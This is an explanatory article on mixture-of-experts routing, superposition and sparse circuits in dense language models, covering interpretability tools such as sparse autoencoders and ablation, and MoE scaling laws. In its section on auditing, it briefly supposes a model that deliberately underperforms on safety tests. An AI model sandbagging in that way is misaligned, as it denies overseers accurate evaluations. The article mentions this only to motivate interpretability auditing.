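# Mixture-of-experts routing and implicit sparse circuits in dense models: scaling, specialisation and interpretability

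## Two ways to use part of a network on each token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layers process each token on its own. A dense model uses all its weights, the learned numbers that define the network, on every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each feed-forward layer consists of many parallel feed-forward networks called experts. A small learned component called the router picks a few experts for each token.

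Both designs rely on only part of the network for each token. The MoE model is built to do this. The dense model runs every weight, but most of its neurons contribute little or nothing on any given token, and which ones contribute changes with the input. This could help researchers explain a model's behaviour, because if a behaviour depends on a small part of the network, they might find that part, interpret it and change it. Researchers disagree about which design makes this easier.

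### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads this vector, computes something, and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. In symbols, with $r^{(l)}$ for the stream at layer $l$:

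$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

Because the stream is a plain sum, one can ask how much a single layer, neuron or expert added to it.

The feed-forward layer is a sum too. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, write it as

$$f(x) = \sum_i \sigma(\langle k_i, x\rangle)\, v_i$$

where $i$ runs over the layer's neurons. The vector $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ matches against the input $x$, and $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the stream when the match is good. The activation function $\sigma$ sits between the two. In the models Li and colleagues studied it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron with a poor match adds nothing at all.

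Current models mostly use a gated version, which *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) writes as $W_d((W_u x) \odot \sigma(W_g x))$. Each neuron computes two numbers from the input and multiplies them, and the columns of $W_d$ correspond to the $v_i$. The activation function in these models is usually smooth and gives values near zero but rarely exactly zero. A dense model computes all of its neurons on every token, whether or not they matter.

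### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer puts $N$ feed-forward networks where the dense model has one. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out the usual procedure. The router reads the stream vector $x$ and produces $N$ scores, one per expert. The layer keeps the $k$ highest scores and drops the rest, which is top-$k$ selection. A softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one, then gives each surviving expert $E_i$ a weight $g_i$, and every other expert gets zero. The chosen experts process $x$, and the layer outputs the weighted sum:

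$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Suppose there are four experts with scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and $k = 2$. The softmax of 2.0 and 1.0 is 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_2(x)$, and the other two experts never run. The saving comes from this step: total parameters grow with $N$, while the experts' work on each token grows only with $k$. (A router can also drift into sending nearly everything to a few favourites. This is routing collapse, and developers usually add a balancing term to the training objective to prevent it.)

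*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) writes the MoE layer as a double sum, over experts and then over the neurons in each expert, with every neuron's contribution scaled by its expert's routing weight. In that form, an MoE layer is a very wide feed-forward layer whose neurons are grouped into blocks. The router switches off whole blocks before anything in them is computed, whereas in a dense layer each neuron's own activation function switches it off after the model has already done the computation.

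Some models add shared experts, which run on every token alongside the ones the router picks. The MoE model in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) has 8 shared experts per layer and 64 routed ones, of which 8 run on a given token. The report also explains why designers now commonly prefer many small experts, called fine-grained experts, to a few large ones. They give the router more combinations to choose from for the same number of total and active parameters.

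Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows how many more. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 48 layers with 128 experts in each, uses 8 per token, and has no shared experts. That makes 6,144 experts in all. A token visits 384 of them, 6.25% of the experts in each layer. The number of ways to pick 8 experts from 128 is

$$\binom{128}{8} = \frac{128!}{8!\,120!} \approx 1.43 \times 10^{12}$$

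or about 1.4 trillion possible sets in one layer, and the model makes a fresh choice in each of the 48. Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier MoE model with eight experts per layer and two in use, has 28 possible pairs. With 28 pairs one could imagine studying every combination. With 1.4 trillion, anyone who hopes to read the model through its routing has to hope that single experts mean something by themselves, or that the model uses only a tiny and orderly fraction of the possible sets.

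*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that the same model has 30.5 billion parameters in total and 3.3 billion active ones, about 11%. This is more than 6.25% because attention and the other parts outside the experts run on every token. These figures imply that the experts contain about 29 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 1.5 billion, so a little under half of the weights used on any one token are used on every token. An MoE model is therefore still partly dense, and a behaviour produced by its attention layers will not show up directly in the choice of experts.

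Jacobs and colleagues proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, before the transformer. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of early versions that ran every expert on every input and used the gate only to weight the outputs. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the sparsely gated layer, which runs only the top $k$ experts. Others then built this layer into transformers, and releases of large MoE language models multiplied in 2024.

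### Routing, activation and weight sparsity

In the literature, "sparse" refers to at least three different properties of a network, and a model can have one without the others.

| | What is zero or unused | For how long | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing sparsity | Experts outside the top $k$ | One token | The designer fixes $k$ and $N$; training settles which tokens go to which experts |
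| Activation sparsity | Neurons at zero, or close enough to ignore | One token | Usually emerges in training, though a designer can impose it |
| Weight sparsity | Individual weights | Permanently | The designer imposes it during or after training |

Routing sparsity is the fraction $k/N$, and a smaller fraction means sparser routing. Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 0.06, is sparser than Mixtral, at 0.25.

Activation sparsity can emerge during training even when nothing in the architecture or training objective is meant to produce it. Li and colleagues found this in T5-Base, a Google language model with ReLU neurons. At the start of training, about half of the neurons were nonzero on a typical input, as expected from random weights. By the end, the average was 2.7%. Gated models seldom produce exact zeros, so Szatkowski and colleagues measure their sparsity by setting the smallest activations to zero and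 finding the highest level of sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its performance.

Weight sparsity hardly occurs in ordinary language models unless someone imposes it. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did so in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also point out that MoE models have dense weights, since almost all of the weights in each expert are nonzero. "Sparsity" can therefore refer to either weights or routing, and evidence that weight sparsity makes a model readable does not automatically apply to routing.

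### Features, superposition and circuits

Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that a model represents, and they usually think of it as a direction in the model's activations. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can hold more features than they have neurons by representing features as directions. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

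Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers on each neighbour at cos 72°, or about 0.31 of its strength. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A ReLU can filter out these faint readings as long as few features are active together, so the arrangement is useful only for rare features. Larger spaces can fit far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

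This is superposition, in which a network represents or computes more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones. This conjecture is the main reason to look for sparse circuits inside dense models. They demonstrated superposition only in toy networks and were unsure how much of what they saw carries over to real ones.

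Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. A monosemantic neuron would respond to only one of these. Similarly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

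A circuit is a small set of connected components that carries out a particular behaviour. One of the clearest known examples comes from a weight-sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code. This circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects that a string has opened, another records whether the opening mark was single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the place where the string must close.

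A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling features back out of superposition. It is a small added network with a wide middle layer. An encoder maps the model's activations $x$ to a long list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them. Training typically minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$$

so that the rebuilt activations are accurate while only a few features are active at a time. Each decoder column is then a candidate feature direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that features obtained in this way scored as more interpretable, on average, than single neurons did. In another case, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report, a single SAE feature tracked whether a sentence was grammatically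 acceptable more accurately than the official labels in the dataset.

The same review reports a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, because the SAE left out information that GPT-4 uses.

Ablation and activation patching test what a component causes. Ablation removes the component's output, for instance by freezing it at its average value. When Gao and colleagues ablated everything except the string-closing circuit, the model could still do the task, but performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a different run. For example, researchers can run a model on "the capital of France is" and swap in one component's activations from "the capital of Italy is".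 If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. Sharkey and colleagues caution that this test can't detect information the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

### Locating, auditing and editing a behaviour

With these tools we can say what "easier to understand" would mean. Locating a behaviour means finding the parts of the model that cause it. Many methods find parts that only correlate with it. For example, an expert that runs often on French text may or may not be responsible for the model's ability to process French. Sharkey and colleagues list the usual standards for a circuit. It should reproduce what the whole network does on the task (faithfulness), contain no unnecessary parts (minimality), and include everything that matters (completeness).

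Auditing a model means checking what it computes without knowing the answer beforehand. This is harder because the auditor has no set of examples to start from. Someone worried that a model deliberately underperforms on safety tests may have no confirmed case of it doing so, and must work from the model's components towards the behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between finding the components that play a given role and finding the roles that given components play. The most ambitious audit would list every feature in the model, which Elhage and colleagues regard as a promising route to showing that certain harmful circuits are absent. Superposition is an obstacle to this, because it means that the features do not correspond to individual neurons.

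Editing a model means changing one behaviour without changing the others. For example, a good edit to a model's answer about the capital of France leaves its answer about the capital of Italy unchanged. Locating the parts of a model that cause a behaviour does not guarantee that one can edit it, because the same parts may also cause many other behaviours.

Elhage and colleagues made the initial case for MoE models in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Neurons that handle German aren't needed for French text, so a model can keep them in an expert that seldom runs and have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Because each neuron then takes less computation, the model gains less from using one neuron for several features. The router also records which experts ran on each token. Sharkey and colleagues say that individual experts may become interpretable if there are enough of them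 and few enough are active.

One argument for dense models is that an analyst can look for whatever groups of neurons training produced. Experts force neurons to switch on and off in groups of a fixed size, but the neurons behind a behaviour may not form groups of that size. Zhou and colleagues find that the neurons that matter for one subject, such as medicine or code, are spread over experts that also serve other subjects. A dense model also has no router, so an edit to one layer cannot change which experts later layers select.

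## Theory: how many computations a dense layer can share

Two features that rarely occur together can share a neuron with little error. Suppose a layer has room for one more number but has two features to store. Each feature is absent on most tokens and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues. The layer could store one feature and drop the other, or store one as a positive number and the other as a negative one, then separate them with ReLUs when it reads them back. If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, dropping one gives an average squared error of $p/3$. Sharing gives $p^2/3$, because errors occur only when both features are present.

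For features present on 1% of tokens, sharing produces a hundredth of the error that dropping does. For features that are always present, sharing produces the larger error. Its error is 1/3, while a layer that dropped one feature and always guessed its average value would have an error of only 1/12.

Features in real text are not independent, so the harm from interference between two features depends on how often they occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that often occurred together tended to be at right angles, where they don't interfere, and features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

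A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The obvious circuit needs two neurons per input, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, but when the inputs were sparse, the trained network used the same neurons for more than one input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network limited the resulting interference. Where one neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, another lowered it, and a final ReLU set any negative result to zero.

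### Computing every pair

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) works out how far this sharing can go on a simple task. The input is a list of $m$ features, each on or off. For every pair of features, the network must output the logical AND, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The naive solution uses one neuron per pair, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

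The analysis assumes that at most $s$ features are on at once, where $s$ is small and fixed. The outputs need only be approximately correct, meaning that some weighted sum of the neurons must be within $\varepsilon$ of the correct answer on every input that meets this limit.

In their construction, each neuron sums a random subset of the features and subtracts 1. After the ReLU, the neuron is active only if at least two of its features are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets include both members of a particular pair shows whether that pair is on.

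Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each reads any given feature with a probability of 5%, so it reads about 50 of the 1,000 features. About 25 neurons will read both "French" and "cooking". On a French recipe, all 25 are active and their average output is 1. On a French contract, "French" and "law" are on, so only those of the 25 that also read "law" respond. That is about 5% of them, so the average is about 0.05 when it should be 0. The 10,000 neurons can therefore detect all 499,500 pairs of features with a small typical error, and each neuron contributes to about 1,225 pairs. If ten features were on at once, the error would be about 0.45, so the construction needs sparse inputs.

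In their abstract, Hänni and colleagues put the number of neurons at about $m^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the input features are in superposition. For 1,000 features, that is on the order of 100 neurons. Their theorem for a single layer is stronger, at $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, where $\sqrt{m}$ is about 32 for the same number of features.

These are growth rates, and the logarithms are large. If each input feature arrives on its own line, with no superposition, the full formula is proportional to $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$. With natural logarithms, $\log^8 m$ at 1,000 features is about 5 million, ten times as many neurons as the naive solution uses. The proven version saves neurons only with tens of thousands of features or more, even if the unknown constant in front is 1. (The French example gets by with fewer because 0.05 is a typical error, and the theorem covers every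 permitted input.)

Errors are a bigger problem across several layers, since each layer can amplify the previous layer's errors. Hänni and colleagues put a correction layer after each computing layer to reduce the interference. They conclude that a network with $d$ neurons per layer can emulate a circuit about $d^{1.5}$ gates wide, at twice the circuit's depth, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. This is the inverse of the $m^{2/3}$ relation. For example, a network 10,000 neurons wide could emulate a circuit about a million gates wide. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is only a proof sketch. As weak evidence that a real model corrects errors, Hänni and colleagues point to plateaus in GPT-2 Small, which are regions where small changes to the activations hardly change the output.

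### The limit set by the weights

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit from the other side. Consider an architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs, with its weights determining which list. There are so many possible lists that singling one out takes about $m' \log m'$ bits, and the weights have to hold those bits. A layer with $d$ neurons and $d$ inputs has $d^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then

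$$d \gtrsim \sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

and $d$ neurons can compute at most about $d^2/\log d$ features. Adler and Shavit also built a network that nearly reaches the limit. It needs about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, gets every output exactly right when at most two features are on, and can run many times in sequence without accumulating errors.

For a million outputs, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, the lower limit is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000. Storing which few of a million features are on takes a number of dimensions proportional to $\log m'$, which is about 20. Computing the outputs takes many more neurons than storage takes dimensions, but still far fewer neurons than there are outputs.

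The same formula gives about 3,000 neurons for 499,500 outputs, thirty times the figure from Hänni and colleagues' abstract. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results don't conflict because "all pairs" is a single fixed function, so the weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute. A trained model is probably closer to Adler and Shavit's case, because it needs particular combinations of features and has little use for most others. For circuits with many layers, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts Hänni and colleagues' $d^{1.5}$ with the nearly quadratic capacity that Adler and Shavit get by thresholding after each stage.

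In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the question from logic gates to whole networks. They asked how many small networks fit inside a large one if only a few are active on any given input, and found that the number grows with the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons. They later added a note that some of the mathematics was wrong, because the errors grow too fast over several layers.

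*Circuits in Superposition 2* repairs the construction. It copies each neuron of a small network onto several neurons of the large one and limits the overlap, so that neurons from different small networks share at most one of these copies. Averaging the copies recovers the original value. If the large network has $d$ neurons per layer, the small ones have $c$, and $z$ of them are active at once, the number that fits is, up to logarithms,

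$$T \approx \frac{d^2}{z^2 c^2}$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, $c = 10$ and $z = 3$, this is about 110,000 small networks. If each network had its own neurons, the layer could hold 1,000.

The largest errors in this construction appear only from the second layer on, so a one-layer toy model doesn't show them. An active circuit leaks a little signal into the inactive circuits that share its neurons, and in the next layer the weights of those circuits pass the leak back as noise. In a hand-coded test in *Rotations in Superposition*, the scheme worked when $T(c/d)^2$ was below 0.004. That would allow 4,000 small networks in the example above, still four times as many as without sharing. But the large network must be at least 250 times as wide as the small ones before sharing gains anything. Bushnaq and Mendel don't know whether real data is sparse in the way their scheme requires.

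### Does training find shared circuits?

People designed all of these constructions by hand, and training might never produce anything like them. Much of the argument about this concerns one small network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Without superposition, the network could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest, for an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network's error was lower, which looked like computation in superposition.

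Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. Braun and colleagues embedded the 100 inputs as nearly perpendicular directions in a larger space, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Because the directions were not exactly perpendicular, the inputs leaked into one another. The neurons could partly cancel this leak, which lowered the error without computing any more ReLUs.

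When Bhagat and colleagues removed the leak, the network no longer beat the 50-function baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with the leak fell back to the baseline as soon as they continued training it without the leak. I expect genuine computation in superposition to survive both changes.

 

They did not fully work out how the trained network operates, and they kept "probably" in the title.

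Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then obtained the missing behaviour by changing the loss. They removed the residual connection, which also removed the leak, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With this loss the network learned all 100 functions about equally well, whereas with squared error it again learned half of them and ignored the rest. Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers.

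The exponent affects whether it is better to sacrifice one feature or spread the error across both. An error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives a sum of squares of 1, while an error of 0.8 on both gives 1.28, so an exponent of 2 favours sacrificing one feature. With an exponent of 4, the sums are 1 and 0.82, which favours spreading the error. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly.

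In the fourth-power network, each input activates 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was the second input's in every pair they tested. The set of active neurons therefore identifies the feature, much as Hänni and colleagues' random subsets do. Sharing neurons also makes the outputs about 19% too small.

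This shows that ordinary gradient training can produce computation in superposition, at least in one layer. It doesn't show whether language models do it, because they train on a different loss from these two, the negative log-probability of the next token.

Training can also produce sharing that looks quite unlike the sparse constructions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 neurons on the all-pairs AND task, with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time. Each neuron ended up with a nonzero weight on every input, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. Adding the outputs of the groups where the signs agree and subtracting those of the groups where they differ gives the AND.

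Every neuron therefore contributes to all 4,950 outputs. The network didn't give each output its own neuron even when it had enough. Newgas supplied plenty of readout weights and kept the inputs and outputs out of superposition, so the experiment tests only neuron sharing.

Other small networks fall in between. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in toy networks trained by gradient descent. The technique routes inputs to channels dedicated to particular outputs. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, found a network that behaves like a Bloom filter, a data structure that records many items in shared bits, but did not fully explain how it works. *Computation in Superposition* describes a network that was trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names and only partly uses a handcrafted mechanism.

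### Reading a shared layer, and an expert

If dense layers work like this, looking at a single neuron reveals little about which circuit is running. Removing it would weaken many circuits slightly and might break none of them. In the fourth-power network, each neuron makes up between a fifth and a seventh of the code for each of about 11 features. A single weight is also hard to attribute to one circuit. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, each weight of the large network is the sum of contributions from all the circuits that use the two neurons it connects.

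The theory also gives a reason to distrust probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a feature can be read from a model's activations. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. A probe can therefore find a feature that the model never uses, and so might an SAE. To show that the model uses the feature requires an intervention, such as ablation.

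Hänni and colleagues informally estimate that a layer of width $d$ can store and compute with about $d^2$ features, and they suggest that SAE dictionaries should grow at the same rate. By this estimate, an auditor who wants to list every feature in a single layer of width 4,096 could have nearly 17 million to list.

Locating a single behaviour may be easier. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, features that occurred together were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition. If language models are similar, a researcher who studies one narrow kind of text can treat the features active in that text as almost separate. Few circuits are active on any one input, so there is a sparse circuit to find even if all its neurons are shared with other circuits.

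Elhage and colleagues argue only tentatively that MoE models have less need for sharing, and write in their introduction only that superposition "might also suggest a theory" of why MoE models perform well. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to any architecture, including each expert, which is itself a small dense network. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million weights. At one bit per weight, and ignoring constants, their formula allows about 260,000 outputs in that expert, far more than it has neurons.

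Routing increases the loss from making features share neurons. Suppose a feature is present on 0.1% of tokens, and the router sends all of those tokens to one expert, which runs on 6.25% of tokens overall. The feature is then present on 1.6% of the tokens that the expert processes. For two such features in the example at the start of this section, sharing adds 1.6% as much loss as dropping one, up from 0.1%. Dropping one still adds about 60 times as much loss as sharing, so routing alone creates little pressure for an expert to keep its features separate, although toy MoE models can test how training responds to the difference. This calculation also favours separation. If an expert handles unrelated subjects, many of its features almost never occur together, and sharing neurons between them adds even less loss.

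## Training experiments: what experts buy for a given budget

An expert takes up memory as long as the model is loaded, but it uses computation only on the tokens routed to it. Whether an MoE model beats a dense one therefore depends on which resource is held equal between them. Researchers have held different resources equal, so some of their conclusions look contradictory.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) gives the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token:

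$$C \approx 6 N_a D$$

Here $N_a$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Total parameters, $N$, do not appear. The compute that trains a dense model with 2 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens would also train an MoE model with 2 billion active and 20 billion total parameters on the same text, but the MoE model needs ten times the memory. The same compute would also train an MoE model with 0.4 billion active and 2 billion total parameters on 200 billion tokens, which is five times as much text.

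### Compute, data and memory

In a comparison at equal active compute, both models have the same active parameters and the same training tokens, and the MoE model may have many more total parameters. This is the comparison that matters to a developer with a large data centre, who can spread the extra weights over many machines. (A dense model could also save computation by skipping its inactive neurons, but these experiments run all of them.)

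MoE models usually outperform dense models on these terms, but very small ones need to train on a lot of text first. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense models when both were trained on 200 million tokens, the amount suggested by the standard guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. They did better with 4 billion tokens. At 20 million active parameters, the MoE models did worse with 400 million tokens and better with 2 billion.

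Comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model on equal training data matters to a developer who is running out of good text. The two models read the same tokens but may differ in size and compute. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, cite an early DeepSeek model with 16 billion total and 2.5 billion active parameters, which matched a 7-billion-parameter dense model on the same data. The DeepSeek model used about a third of the dense model's compute and more than twice its memory.

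Comparing models at equal total parameters, or equal memory, matters to anyone who has to fit a model onto particular hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an MoE model with 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. Their memory supplies 1.2 terabytes per second, so at one byte per weight, reading the active weights for a token takes about 0.035 seconds, while reading all 816 billion would take 0.68 seconds. A dense model of this size would therefore fit on the same computers but, for a single user, take about twenty times as long per token.

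A server that handles many users at once gets less of this benefit, because their tokens go to different experts and the hardware has to read most of the weights anyway. Li and colleagues give this as a reason to include total parameters when estimating the cost of running a model, as well as the cost of storing it.

### What the scaling laws say

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) from its size and training data. Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted an early one for MoE models. In its simplest form, with $E$ experts added to a dense model of size $N$, it is

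$$\log L = a \log N + b \log E + c \log N \log E + d$$

The fitted $c$ was positive, so extra experts helped large models less than small ones and would eventually stop helping. But Clark and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, which left the largest ones short of data.

Krajewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let data grow with model size and found the opposite, that the advantage of MoE models widens with the budget. They also varied granularity, $G$, which is how many times smaller an expert is than an ordinary feed-forward layer:

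$$L = c + \left(\frac{g}{G^{\gamma}} + a\right)\frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

A higher $G$ lowers the loss, with diminishing returns. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes an intermediate case in which adding experts mostly changes the constants of the scaling law and leaves its exponents unchanged. In that case, the advantage of MoE models would neither shrink nor grow much with scale.

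Later laws treat sparsity as something to optimise. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, define $S$ as the fraction of experts that a token does not use, so a higher $S$ means a sparser model. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits their formula to new runs, with a slightly different definition of $S$:

$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{(1-S)^{\lambda}} + \frac{j}{(1-S)^{\delta} N^{\gamma}} + e$$

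The first two terms are the familiar ones for model size and data. The next two account for sparsity, and the second of these lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. In these fits, raising $S$ lowered the best achievable loss at every compute budget, and the best model had more total parameters and fewer active ones. Within the range tested, a sparser model is therefore always better if compute is the only constraint. Memory and the time machines spend exchanging data limit how sparse developers can make their models.

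Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, took memory into account. Their formula keeps the two terms of the dense law but lets the constants and exponents depend on the number of experts, through an adjusted count $\hat{E}$:

$$L = a\hat{E}^{\delta} N_a^{\alpha + \gamma \ln \hat{E}} + b\hat{E}^{\omega} D^{\beta + \zeta \ln \hat{E}} + c$$

Their rule of thumb is that an MoE model with E experts, where E is at most eight, beats a dense model with the same total parameters if it trains on E times as many tokens. So an MoE model can also be the better choice for a fixed memory budget, but it needs more training text.

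Ant Group's Ling team put the advantage at equal loss into one number. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian and colleagues define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE model needs:

$$EL = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}}$$

In one set of training experiments, the compute advantage of MoE models over dense models, called leverage, rose as the active share fell and as the compute budget grew, and it peaked at a moderate granularity. In a test where both models were trained on the same trillion tokens, an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters performed about as well as a dense model with 6.1 billion and took about a seventh of the compute.

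The number of active parameters alone is a poor guide to an MoE model's quality. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) compared models trained on the same number of tokens. Total parameters alone predicted the loss with a fit of 0.926, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.641 for active parameters alone. Adding a sparsity term to total parameters raised the fit to 0.983. These figures depend on how widely the experiments varied each quantity, but active parameters predicted the loss less well than total parameters even though models with more active parameters also received more compute.

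As the compute budget grows, the best split also gives a larger share to the experts relative to attention, so more of the model's work depends on routing. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) fits the best ratio of expert compute to attention compute as a power of the total budget, with exponent $0.24\,(1-S)^{0.21}$, where $1-S$ is the fraction of experts each token uses. With ten times the budget, the best ratio rises by about 51% if each token uses one expert in four, and by about 36% if it uses one in sixteen.

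### Equal size, compute and data at once

Li and colleagues ran the hardest test for MoE models, keeping total parameters, training compute and data all equal. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters, more than 50 with about 7 billion, and a smaller set with 3 billion. They first searched for a good MoE design and chose one dense layer followed by MoE layers with a shared expert. Then they varied the share of parameters active on each token from 8.7% to 58%.

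With 2 billion parameters and equal compute, the MoE models outperformed the dense model when roughly 15% to 48% of their parameters were active, and did best at about 20%. Models with less than 15% active did worse than the dense model.

At the best share, the MoE model beat the dense one by only 0.0064 bits per character, on a measure where these models score about 0.5. Li and colleagues also trained a dense model with nearly twice the compute, because MoE training tends to use hardware less efficiently. That model beat the best MoE model by 0.0049 bits per character. A developer whose hardware runs MoE training at half the speed of dense training would therefore do slightly better with a dense model of the same size.

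A model that uses a fifth of its parameters on each token needs less compute per token, so with the same compute budget the best MoE model was still trained on 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense one. To remove this difference, Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter MoE models on only the text used for the dense models, repeating it up to 8.3 times for the sparsest. Repetition made the MoE models slightly worse, but those near the best share of active parameters still beat the dense models on validation text.

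The 7-billion-parameter dense model may have been a weak baseline. It was trained on 68 billion tokens, or about 10 per parameter, although Li and colleagues say their dense baselines had at least 20. The 2-billion-parameter comparison doesn't have this problem, but they didn't test repeated data there.

Li and colleagues also disagree with Abnar and colleagues' finding that larger models should be sparser. In their own experiments, the best active share was about 20% at all three model sizes. They suspect that Abnar and colleagues' models, which had up to 30 billion parameters and a budget of $10^{20}$ operations each, were undertrained. By the formula at the start of this section, a 30-billion-parameter model with 5% active would get about 11 billion tokens from that budget, or 0.4 per parameter.

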